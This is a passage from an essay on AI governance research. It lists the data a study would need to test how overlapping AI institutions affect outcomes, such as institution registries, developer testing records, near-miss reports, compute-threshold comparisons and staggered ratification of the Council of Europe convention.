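### The data a real test would need

Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring whether institutions' rules conflict, whether the institutions coordinate, and whether they move to fill gaps. They suggested using surveys, citation networks and language-processing software. The software would need supervision, because a program that matched names would count the new talks between the US and China twice. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

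Monitoring of this kind would describe the complex better but would still not reveal its effects. For that, researchers would need at least the following:

- A yearly list of AI institutions with their members, tasks and dates, including those that closed. The records should also show when one institution defers to another.
- Governments' positions on each topic before an institution deals with it. Recording alignment afterwards would mix it up with the institution's success.
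- The behaviour of developers, such as which tests they run, which failures they report and which releases they delay, with an outside body able to check the answers.
- Near misses as well as disasters. Aviation safety improved partly through reports of accidents that almost happened, and rare catastrophes leave no other large sample.
- A comparison group that did not choose its own treatment. A rule that applies only to models above a certain amount of computing power creates one, because models just below the limit escape the rule and should otherwise be similar.

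Companies may deliberately keep a model just under such a limit, which would spoil the comparison, so researchers would have to check whether unusually many models fall there. Even a valid comparison would measure only the effect of one rule. To study the effect of regime complexity, researchers would need a second institution to issue an overlapping rule for some of those models while the others remained under one authority.

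The Council of Europe convention allows a weaker version of this test, since countries will ratify it at different times. Researchers could record how public agencies use AI before and after each ratification, and compare countries that also belong to other AI bodies with those that don't. They would have to start before most countries ratify, because if an agency kept no record of how often it checked an AI system's decisions, nobody can reconstruct that later.
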